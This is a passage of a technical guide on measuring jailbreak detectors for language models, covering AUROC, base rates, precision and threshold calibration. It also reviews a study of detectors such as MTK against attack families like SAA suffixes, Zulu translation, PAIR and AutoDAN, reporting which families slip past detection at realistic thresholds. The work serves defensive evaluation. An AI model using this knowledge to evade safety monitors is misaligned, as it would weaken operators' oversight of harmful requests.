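AUROC = ∫ Pr(S₊ > t) g(t) dt = Pr(S₊ > S₋)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, with ties counted as half. The area under the ROC curve equals this probability because it is the average, over all harmless prompts, of the fraction of attacks that score higher.

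In the first section's example of eight invented prompts, each of the five harmless prompts adds 0.2 to the false-positive rate, so the area consists of five strips, each 0.2 wide. The height of each strip is the share of attacks that score above that harmless prompt. One of the three attacks scores above the highest-scoring harmless prompt, two score above the next, and all three score above each of the other three. The area is therefore 0.2 × (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.80, which matches the 12 correct pairs out of 15.

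Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, who were using ROC curves to judge imaging systems. They stressed that it holds whatever the distribution of the scores, and that the Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one group tends to have higher values than another, gives the same number. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal), and the area under the curve was 0.893. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area under the ROC Curve*, examined the area as a way to evaluate machine-learning algorithms.

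The calculation also works from the side of the attacks. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t), with t set to each attack's score in turn

One minus the AUROC is the false-positive rate that a developer would have to accept, on average, to catch a randomly chosen attack. With an AUROC of 0.95, that average is 5%. If every attack requires a rate of 5%, the detector catches nothing at a limit of 1%. If 19 attacks in 20 require no false positives and the last one scores below every harmless prompt, the detector catches 95% of attacks at 1% or any stricter limit.

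### False-positive rates below 1%

The detection rate can't exceed 1, so the part of the curve between false-positive rates of 0 and 1% adds at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that catches nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates has an AUROC of 0.99.

More generally, because the curve never falls, the detection rate at a false-positive rate f must lie between these limits:

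1 − (1 − AUROC)/f ≤ TPR(f) ≤ AUROC/(1 − f)

A calculated limit below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.95 allows a detection rate anywhere from 0 to 96%, and an AUROC of 0.99 allows anything from 0 to 100%. Only an AUROC above 0.99 guarantees any detection at that false-positive rate. At 0.995 the detector must catch at least half of the attacks, and at 0.999 at least 90%.

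*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), a paper on detecting break-ins to computer systems, points out that a dip in the ROC curve is the sign of a faulty detector, because a partly random one would do better. A developer using the detector that catches nothing below a 1% false-positive rate could set the threshold just past the jump and flag a random half of the prompts that score above it. That would catch half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. But the developer would first have to know about the dip, which the AUROC doesn't show.

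### Estimating detection from AUROC

A simple model gives a rough idea of what to expect between those limits. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores follow the same distribution shifted up by d. The difference between a random attack's score and a random harmless score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2), and therefore d = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

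where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. To get a chosen false-positive rate, the developer puts the threshold at the matching normal quantile z, which is 2.33 for 1%. The share of attacks above it is

TPR = Φ(√2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − z)

| AUROC | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 1% | Detection at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
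| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

Under this model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the table, a small increase near the top of the scale, from 0.95 to 0.99, raises the detection rate at the same false-positive rate by 33 percentage points.

The model works even if the scores aren't normal, as long as some order-preserving transformation makes both groups normal with the same spread. Such a transformation leaves the ROC curve unchanged. In medicine, assuming normal distributions has worked reasonably well. Hanley and McNeil report that data from imaging and perception studies fit them, and according to Hanley (1996), two investigators looked for cases in which the approach would seriously mislead and found none. Those findings concern ratings, such as a radiologist's degree of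 suspicion. Hanley and McNeil warn that scores computed from a patient's symptoms may not fit normal distributions, and a detector's scores are more like these than like ratings.

One way for the model to fail is that attack scores are more or less spread out than harmless ones. If the attacks' standard deviation is σ, the formulas become

AUROC = Φ(d/√(1 + σ²)) and TPR = Φ((d − z)/σ)

With the AUROC fixed at 0.95, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is 75% if σ is 2, 50% if σ is 1 and only 16% if σ is 0.5. The curves cross, even though the area under each is the same. A small σ is plausible for attacks built from one template, since they may get similar scores and so fall on the same side of the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues measured a case like this, where detection of one attack family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

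The model also fails if a few harmless prompts score very high. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts, perhaps questions about medical waste or crime fiction, score above every attack, and the other 98% score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.98, and the model predicts a detection rate of 72% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the actual detection rate is zero. The table is therefore useful for judging whether a reported AUROC is promising, but it can't replace a measured detection rate.

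### Precision when attacks are rare

A developer can't work out how many of a detector's flags will be correct from its detection rate and false-positive rate alone. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is attacks. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which one in a thousand is an attack, and the detector catches 80% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 800 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

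1. There are 1,000 attacks, and the detector flags 800 of them.
2. There are 999,000 harmless prompts, and it flags 9,990 of them.
3. Precision is 800 / (800 + 9,990), or about 7%.

If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, the detector would flag 999 harmless prompts and precision would be about 44%. For a base rate π, the general formula is

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

The table applies it to the same detector at other base rates.

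| Share of prompts that are attacks | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 7% |

Many test sets contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts, as in the first row. A detector with 99% precision on such a set can have only 7% precision in use, where attacks are rarer. With one attack per thousand prompts and a false-positive rate of 1%, even catching every attack would raise precision only to 9%.

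In computer security, this argument goes back to Axelsson, who called the underlying mistake the base-rate fallacy and introduced it with a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

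He then imagined a small computer network that produced a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would make 2 records in 100,000 suspicious. Even if the system detected every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. These figures were plausible assumptions, not measurements. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), adds that studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggest operators stop trusting a system long before half of its alarms are false, though nobody had tested this with intrusion alarms.

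A medical-imaging competition shows the effect on real data. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) asked 11 teams to detect early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set, where 12% of the images showed such changes. At a threshold that caught 90% of those images, its precision was 32%. When the organisers resampled the test set to 100 normal images for every abnormal one, a ratio they considered realistic, precision at the same detection rate fell to 3.5%.

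How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. A precision of 7% is probably unworkable if a person reviews every flag or the service suspends accounts. If the user just gets a stock refusal, the effect on harmless users depends only on the false-positive rate, which is 10 refusals per 1,000 harmless prompts however common attacks are.

A developer can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every intrusion alarm. For instance, a service might review only accounts with two flags. If one account in a thousand belonged to an attacker, everyone sent two prompts, and the detector's errors were independent, precision would rise from 7% to about 86%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a hospital worker who triggers one false positive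 may well trigger another. Waiting also doesn't help a detector that has to block a dangerous reply the first time.

### Comparing the metrics

Researchers can report several other measures alongside AUROC or instead of it. The last column of the table assumes that only the ratio of attacks to harmless prompts changes, not the kinds of prompt within each class.

| Metric | What it measures | What it hides | Does it change with the class balance? |
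|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Share of attack–harmless pairs ranked correctly | Whether the errors occur at strict or loose thresholds | No |
| Detection at a fixed false-positive rate | Share of attacks caught at, say, 1% false positives | Performance at any other limit | No |
| Partial AUROC | Area under part of the curve, say from 0 to 1% false positives | How detection varies within that range | No |
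| AUPRC | Precision averaged over detection rates | Performance at the threshold in use | Yes |
| F1 | Balance of precision and detection rate at one threshold | Which of the two is weak | Yes |
| Expected cost | Average cost of errors per prompt | The assumptions about costs and base rate | Yes |

The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is closest to what a developer needs to know, and Carlini and colleagues have argued for reporting it in security research. But which detector is best can depend on the false-positive rate the developer will accept, so the best one at 1% may not be the best at 0.1%.

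Partial AUROC measures the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of false-positive rates. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a review for radiologists, treats partial AUROC and the detection rate at a single false-positive rate as useful alternatives to the whole area. The partial area for false-positive rates from 0 to 1% can't exceed 0.01, so researchers often divide it by the width of the range to get the average detection rate. An average of 40% might come from a detector that catches 40% of attacks throughout the range, or from one that catches none at false-positive rates up to 0.5% and 80% above that.

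#### Precision–recall curves

Doubling the number of harmless prompts in the set of eight invented prompts, with the same spread of scores, lowers the AUPRC from 0.76 to 0.64 and leaves the AUROC at 0.80. The ranking of systems can also change. In the oesophagus competition, one team had the highest AUPRC on the full test set (0.822), but another had the highest after resampling (0.532).

McDermott and colleagues derive a formula that makes the difference between the two areas clear:

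AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / Pr(S > t)]

The average again runs over the attacks' scores, and Pr(S > t) is the share of all prompts that score above t. That share is small at a strict threshold, so dividing by it gives more weight to false positives there, whereas AUROC gives every ranking mistake the same weight. In the invented set, "How do I kill a Python process?" scores just above the phishing request, and the crime novel prompt scores just above the Zulu request. Swapping either pair would raise the AUROC to 0.87. Swapping the first pair would also raise the AUPRC to 0.87, but swapping the second would raise it only to 0.81.

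McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which errors do the most harm. They recommend AUROC when this is unknown or when misses are especially harmful, and AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than misses. They reject the common claim that AUPRC is better whenever one class is rare, which they found in 424 papers, 167 of which gave no citation for it.

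They make an exception when a system has to serve several groups fairly. In their simulations, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. When they used AUPRC to choose among random changes to the scores, results improved for the group with more positives and, in one version, the ranking within the other group got worse. On real datasets, the effect was mixed when the groups were similar and grew as they differed more. If the groups were users who write in different languages, choosing a jailbreak detector by AUPRC could favour languages in which attacks are common, although the study didn't test this.

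#### F1 and expected cost

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

The detector with 80% detection and 1% false positives has an F1 of 0.88 on a balanced test set and 0.14 when one prompt in a thousand is an attack. A system that flags every prompt scores 0.67 on the balanced set. F1 at one threshold is also a poor guide to performance at another. In the oesophagus competition, a team reported an F1 of 0.71 on its own validation data, with 66% detection and 78% precision. At the threshold needed for 90% detection, its precision was 9%.

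Expected cost requires the developer to state how bad each kind of error is. If a missed attack costs c₁ and a blocked harmless prompt costs c₂, then

cost per prompt = π·(1 − TPR)·c₁ + (1 − π)·FPR·c₂

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 and follows the normal model, and one prompt in a thousand is an attack. Out of a million prompts, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate misses about 170 attacks and blocks 9,990 harmless prompts. A threshold with a 0.1% rate misses about 420 attacks and blocks 999 harmless prompts. The looser threshold catches about 250 more attacks but blocks 8,991 more harmless prompts, so it is worthwhile only if missing an attack is at least 36 times as bad as blocking a harmless prompt.

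This calculation amounts to measuring accuracy, the share of prompts classified correctly, when the two errors count equally. *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis* (Flach, 2007) shows that points of equal accuracy lie on a straight line in the ROC plot, with a slope equal to the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. With one attack per thousand prompts, the slope is 999, so any increase in the false positive rate lowers accuracy unless the detection rate rises at least 999 times as much. A system that flags nothing has an accuracy of 99.9%, while the detector that catches 80% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate has an accuracy of 99.0%.

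The cost formula depends on the base rate, but the test set doesn't need to have the same base rate as real traffic. Once researchers have measured the detection rate and false-positive rate, they can calculate cost, precision and F1 for any base rate they consider realistic. Someone who has only a published F1 or AUPRC usually can't recalculate it for a different base rate.

### What AUROC does well

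AUROC needs no threshold, so researchers can compare detectors before deciding how many false positives to allow. It can also show whether a detector that fails on new data ranks the prompts wrongly or just needs a new threshold, which the accuracies reported by Wang and colleagues can't show. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless prompts, so its values can be comparable across test sets with different ratios.

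AUROC is also steadier on small samples. Hanley and McNeil give an approximate standard error for n₊ attacks and n₋ harmless prompts, where A is the AUROC:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋) }

Q₁, the probability that two random attacks both outscore one harmless prompt, is approximately A/(2 − A). Q₂, the probability that one attack outscores two harmless prompts, is approximately 2A²/(1 + A). With 100 prompts in each class, as in JailbreakBench, and an AUROC of 0.95, the standard error is 0.016 and the 95% interval is about 0.92 to 0.98.

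The estimated detection rate at 1% false positives is much less certain on the same data, because the threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring harmless prompts. If a researcher sets the threshold so that exactly 1 of the 100 harmless prompts is flagged, the true false-positive rate will lie between about 0.2% and 5.5% in 95% of samples. Under the normal model, the true detection rate at that threshold could be from 31% to 77%. AUROC varies less between samples because it uses all 10,000 pairs, but most of those pairs have little to do with detection at 1% false positives.

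### Pooled attack families

Many evaluations combine several attack families and report one score. If every family is compared with the same harmless prompts, the pooled AUROC is the average of the families' AUROCs, weighted by the number of attacks in each. A family with few attacks may therefore barely lower the pooled score, even if the detector misses it entirely.

| Attack family | Attacks | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives |
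|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 400 | 0.995 | 90% |
| Optimised suffix | 300 | 0.990 | 85% |
| Persuasion | 200 | 0.980 | 75% |
| Translation into Zulu | 100 | 0.700 | 0% |
| All attacks | 1,000 | 0.961 | 76.5% |

The detector has a pooled AUROC of 0.961 but misses every request translated into Zulu. Reporting the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate doesn't solve the problem, because that figure, 76.5%, is also an average. A reader would probably take it to mean that the detector misses about a quarter of attacks of every kind. Axelsson acknowledged a similar limit in his calculation, which treated all intrusions as one class even though a system may respond differently to different kinds.

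The weights come from the test set, and real attackers may use the attack families in different proportions. For example, they might learn that translation works and send more Zulu prompts. If Zulu prompts rose to half of all attacks and the other families kept their proportions relative to one another, the pooled AUROC would fall to 0.845 and detection to 42.5%, even with the same detector and harmless prompts.

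Fawcett (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied to critics who said that ROC analysis can't handle certain changes in class distributions. The curve, and therefore AUROC, stays the same when every kind of attack becomes more common in equal proportion. If only one kind becomes more common, the curve changes, and a base-rate correction can't predict the new curve unless the evaluation reports results for each kind separately.

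## Setting a threshold and checking it on real users' prompts

A developer who accepts a false-positive rate of, say, 1% still has to find the threshold that gives that rate. The usual method needs only harmless prompts.

1. Collect a calibration set of harmless prompts that resemble the traffic the detector will receive. Keep it separate from the training and test data.
2. Score every prompt in the set and sort the scores.
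3. Choose a threshold that leaves the chosen share of the prompts above it.
4. Freeze the threshold, the detector and any reference prompts.
5. Measure the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts and the detection rate on attacks.

The rate chosen in step 3 is the nominal rate, and the rate measured in step 5 is the realised rate.

With a small calibration set, the exact position of the threshold matters. For n prompts and a nominal rate α, a common rule places it at the score with rank

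k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), on detecting groups of AI agents that probe a computer system together, used this rule with 299 harmless examples and a nominal rate of 1%. That gives rank 297. The 299 sorted scores create 300 gaps, counting the two ends, and a new harmless example is equally likely to land in any of them. Three gaps lie above the threshold, so the expected false-positive rate is 3/300, or 1%.

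This reasoning requires the new examples to come from the same source as the calibration examples. Even then, the 1% rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set can give a higher rate. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 1% needs at least 299 harmless prompts, with the threshold at their highest score. The chance that all 299 would fall in the lower 99% of harmless scores is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) points out that 150 normal images can't provide such a guarantee, and the same calculation gives only 78% confidence with 150.

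### A separate threshold for each benchmark

Some evaluations use a different threshold for each benchmark. This overstates how well a deployed detector can do, because its operator can't know which benchmark a user's prompt will resemble. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Harmless scores | Attack scores | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 |
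| Long role-plays | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.75 |

The detector makes no mistakes when each benchmark has its own threshold. If both use 0.35, it flags every harmless role-play prompt, and if both use 0.75, it misses every attack among the short questions.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticise this practice and papers that don't disclose their thresholds. They tested their own detector on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets, using one threshold for all of them. But to compare it with competitors, they reset the threshold on each dataset to match the competitor's published false-positive rate. They acknowledge that this slightly overstates their F1, because they used the same prompts to set the threshold and measure the result. Their main threshold may have the same problem. In one passage they say it came from separate validation data, but in another they describe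 a search over the predictions used for the final results. Any resulting gain in the score is probably small, because they set only one threshold for so many prompts.

The study also shows why F1 is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. In five training runs, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, yet F1 on the test data stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Thresholds that far apart could produce very different numbers of false positives on ordinary traffic, though Goehausen and Sousa call them tightly clustered.

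Keeping the default threshold of 0.5 avoids tuning but can make a good detector look bad. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, found that F1 for Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma peaked at a threshold of about 0.1. A developer can look for a better threshold on development data if the data include harmless prompts. Without them, there are no false positives to count, so lowering the threshold can't make the score worse. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) kept 0.5 because its development data had no harmless prompts.

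The choice of threshold doesn't always matter much. *FanarGuard* (2025), on an Arabic moderation filter that rates text from 1 to 5, used training data to choose a threshold for each model. Switching to the scale's midpoint of 3 lowered average F1 by only 1.2% to 2.4%, but the chosen thresholds were already close to it, between 3.0 and 3.3.

### When new harmless prompts score differently

A frozen threshold can fail badly when new harmless text differs from the calibration text. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail on replies from two models, Luna and Sol. The threshold flagged none of the 192 calibration replies from either model. On 192 new harmless replies, prompted with different templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% for Luna and 35.9% for Sol. The stricter threshold also reduced detection for Luna from 11 of 19 cases to 1.

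A threshold set on one benchmark can produce a false-positive rate above or below its target on another. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on seven models that judge images and text. On a different benchmark, the actual rate ranged from 0.4% to 52.1% when each model used a single wording of the safety question. Averaging the scores from 15 wordings narrowed the range to between 2.6% and 27.0%.

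A detector may still rank prompts well when its threshold has stopped working. *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden triggers planted in a model, found that normal scores, and therefore the best threshold, differed between chat, maths, code and summarisation. The AUROC was still 0.874 on summarisation, the hardest of the four.

### From Dolly to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether jailbreak detector thresholds set on curated prompts also work on real users' prompts. They compared MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect, windowed perplexity and a linear activation probe on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used published attacks from 12 families, including SAA, PAIR, a version of GCG, translations into Zulu and three sets of persuasion prompts. None of the attacks had been adapted to evade these detectors.

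*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MTK, the detector that received the closest attention, and reported a mean AUROC of 0.940 over four models and ten attack methods. At each layer, MTK sorts its reference prompts by distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, then scores how unusual these ranks are for a harmless prompt.

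In their false-positive test, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to flag a nominal 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly. MTK then caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama-2 and flagged 5% of other Dolly prompts. But 300 of MTK's 800 harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly, so the test prompts resembled the examples MTK compared them with.

Tehabsim and colleagues roughly reproduced this result, with 92.9% detection and a false-positive rate near 5% on Dolly. They then applied the Dolly thresholds to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. The table shows the resulting false-positive rates, which should all have been about 5%.

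| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 rates exceed 5%. Chance could explain some of the excess because the calibration set has only 200 prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely push a rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 are higher than that. The results on WildChat were similar.

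Part of the explanation is that MTK and the linear probe both use Dolly prompts as harmless examples, so new Dolly prompts get low scores and produce a low threshold. But GradSafe and the perplexity filter don't use Dolly this way, and their false-positive rates also exceeded 5% on every model. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the problem, because MTK had a lower false-positive rate when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat than when calibrated on Dolly. Thresholds also carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

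Zhang and colleagues had also used ToxicChat, but to compute AUROCs. Tehabsim and colleagues found similar AUROCs for MTK, averaging between 0.912 and 0.962 on the four models. MTK therefore ranked prompts about as well in the second study, but its threshold didn't transfer to real users' prompts.

### Detection after recalibration

The researchers next set new thresholds using ToxicChat. This lowered MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama-2 its average detection rate over the 12 families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The linear probe's fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. Much of both detectors' earlier high detection rates had depended on flagging about one in five harmless prompts.

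Results differ widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. The table covers five of the 12 families, and each cell gives MTK's AUROC followed by its detection rate at the recalibrated 5% threshold. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and DrAttack splits a request into parts.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
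| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |

On Llama-2, MTK has a higher AUROC on SAA attacks than on PAIR attacks, but it catches 11.4% of SAA attacks and 76.8% of PAIR attacks. The normal model predicts that MTK would catch about 72% of SAA attacks, but most of them score just below the threshold.

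The result for SAA doesn't depend on the repeated request in the original attack set. On the replacement set of 850 different requests, MTK caught 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so adding a suffix hid requests that MTK would otherwise have flagged.

Other detectors also had low detection rates on some families of prompts despite a high AUROC. Of the 16 combinations of a model and a detector that reads its internals, 11 had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts. Leaving out SAA only lowers the count to nine.

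Other failures came from how the detector ranked prompts. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, so it ranked nearly all these attacks below the harmless prompts. A threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most harmless prompts.

At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught an average of 41.6% of attacks. MTK averaged between 12.5% and 36.9%, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues had reported 74% at the same false-positive rate, but only for GCG attacks. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA attack on three of the models, but its average across all attack families was at most 17.1%.

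### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's results also depend on which reference prompts it uses. In its released code, the random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, determines the reference prompts, the evaluation sample and the isolation forest. Tehabsim and colleagues ran 50 seeds. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%, although the average AUROC changed relatively little. Detection still ranged from 0% to 100% when they changed only the reference prompts. They caution that the variation between reference sets wasn't consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling test prompts, so the choice of references isn't always the main source of error.

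The seeds in the released code did unusually well. By average AUROC, they ranked first of 50 on Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, and second on Llama-2. A seed picked without regard to its results would rank first or second on a given model about one time in 25. Tehabsim and colleagues say they don't infer why these seeds were selected, and the ranks alone don't show why. Someone who tuned the detector's other settings with one fixed seed could have ended up with settings that suit that seed, without comparing it with any others. Whatever the reason, these seeds are likely to give better results than newly drawn ones.

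Zhang and colleagues reported standard deviations over three runs, and most of MTK's were 0.002 or less. Such small variation in AUROC doesn't rule out large variation in detection at one threshold. They also found that MTK's scores depended on the reference set. Its average AUROC on three attack methods was 0.838 with 200 prompts per class, 0.938 with 800 and 0.906 with 1,600. When they took the references from one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time, the average was 0.880.

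#### Adding one kind of attack

To test the effect of particular references, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts in the form of SAA attacks that didn't overlap with the SAA test prompts. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts from the original source, PKU-SafeRLHF. They refitted the isolation forest and recalibrated the threshold each time. The table shows detection of SAA, then average detection of the other 11 families, both averaged over three reference sets.

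| Reference set | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| SAA-style replacements | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

The SAA-style references greatly improved detection of SAA on three models, while ordinary replacements didn't, which is good evidence that the content of the new references caused the improvement. But detection of the other families fell on all four models, most sharply on Mistral, where detection of SAA fell too. A developer who adds examples of a newly discovered attack therefore needs to test every family again. Adding such examples also gives up one of MTK's claimed advantages, that it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

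Three formatting errors in PKU-SafeRLHF ended up among the harmful references, and on Llama-2 they were often close to SAA prompts. Over the 50 seeds, the AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when the reference set contained more of these errors (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC, so some of MTK's ability to rank SAA attacks apparently came from faulty data. The replacement had little effect on the low detection rate at 5%.

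### Limits of the study

MTK's jump from 11% to 100% detection of SAA on Llama-2, described earlier, is one of the most striking results but also among the least stable. The two false-positive rates, 5.4% and 7.6%, correspond to just 27 and 38 flags on the 500 harmless test prompts. A different calibration sample could move the threshold far enough to change the result completely. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish this case from SAA on Llama-3, which they consider a stable miss.

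The models are small and old, so the exact detection rates may not apply to current ones. Age alone seems unlikely to explain the calibration problem, which arises because Dolly prompts differ from what users type. The comparison between detectors is weaker because the researchers had to adapt GradSafe to every model except Llama-2, and HiddenDetect was designed for models that also take images. The researchers say their results aren't a ranking of detectors.

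WildChat's harmless labels were assigned automatically, and any attacks among those prompts would make the false-positive rate look too high. But removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, and results on ToxicChat were similar overall. Neither collection represents every service, so a developer of a medical or programming assistant should use that service's own traffic and have a person check the highest-scoring prompts for attacks before setting the threshold.

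In the check of harmful replies, only 3 of 40 met a stricter standard. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 20%. Errors by the automated judge affect estimates of how much harm the missed attacks would cause, but not the detection rates, which count prompts from the attack families whether or not the attacks worked.

Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working when the developer updates the underlying model, because the detector's scores may change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a threshold as damaged if an update at least doubles the false-positive rate or cuts it by at least half. A developer can notice either change by checking the rate after each update.

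### How many prompts are enough?

If a detector flags none of 300 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%. A detector with a true rate f would pass all 300 with probability (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is 1%. With no flags in n prompts, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no flags.

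For other results, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If the detector flags a share p of n prompts, the 95% interval is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The table applies it to three invented false-positive counts and three of MTK's results on Llama-2.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 300 harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
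| 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 14 of 19 persuasion attacks caught | 74% | 51% to 88% |
| 40 of 50 TAP attacks caught | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 384 of 500 PAIR attacks caught | 77% | 73% to 80% |

The data are too limited to tell whether MTK is better at catching these persuasion attacks or TAP attacks, which come from a tree-search method related to PAIR. With only 19 persuasion attacks, MTK's true catch rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from just over half to nearly nine in ten.

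The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If a detector flags none of 300 prompts, this formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean false positives are impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on simulated and real evaluations and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results.

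### Resampling whole families

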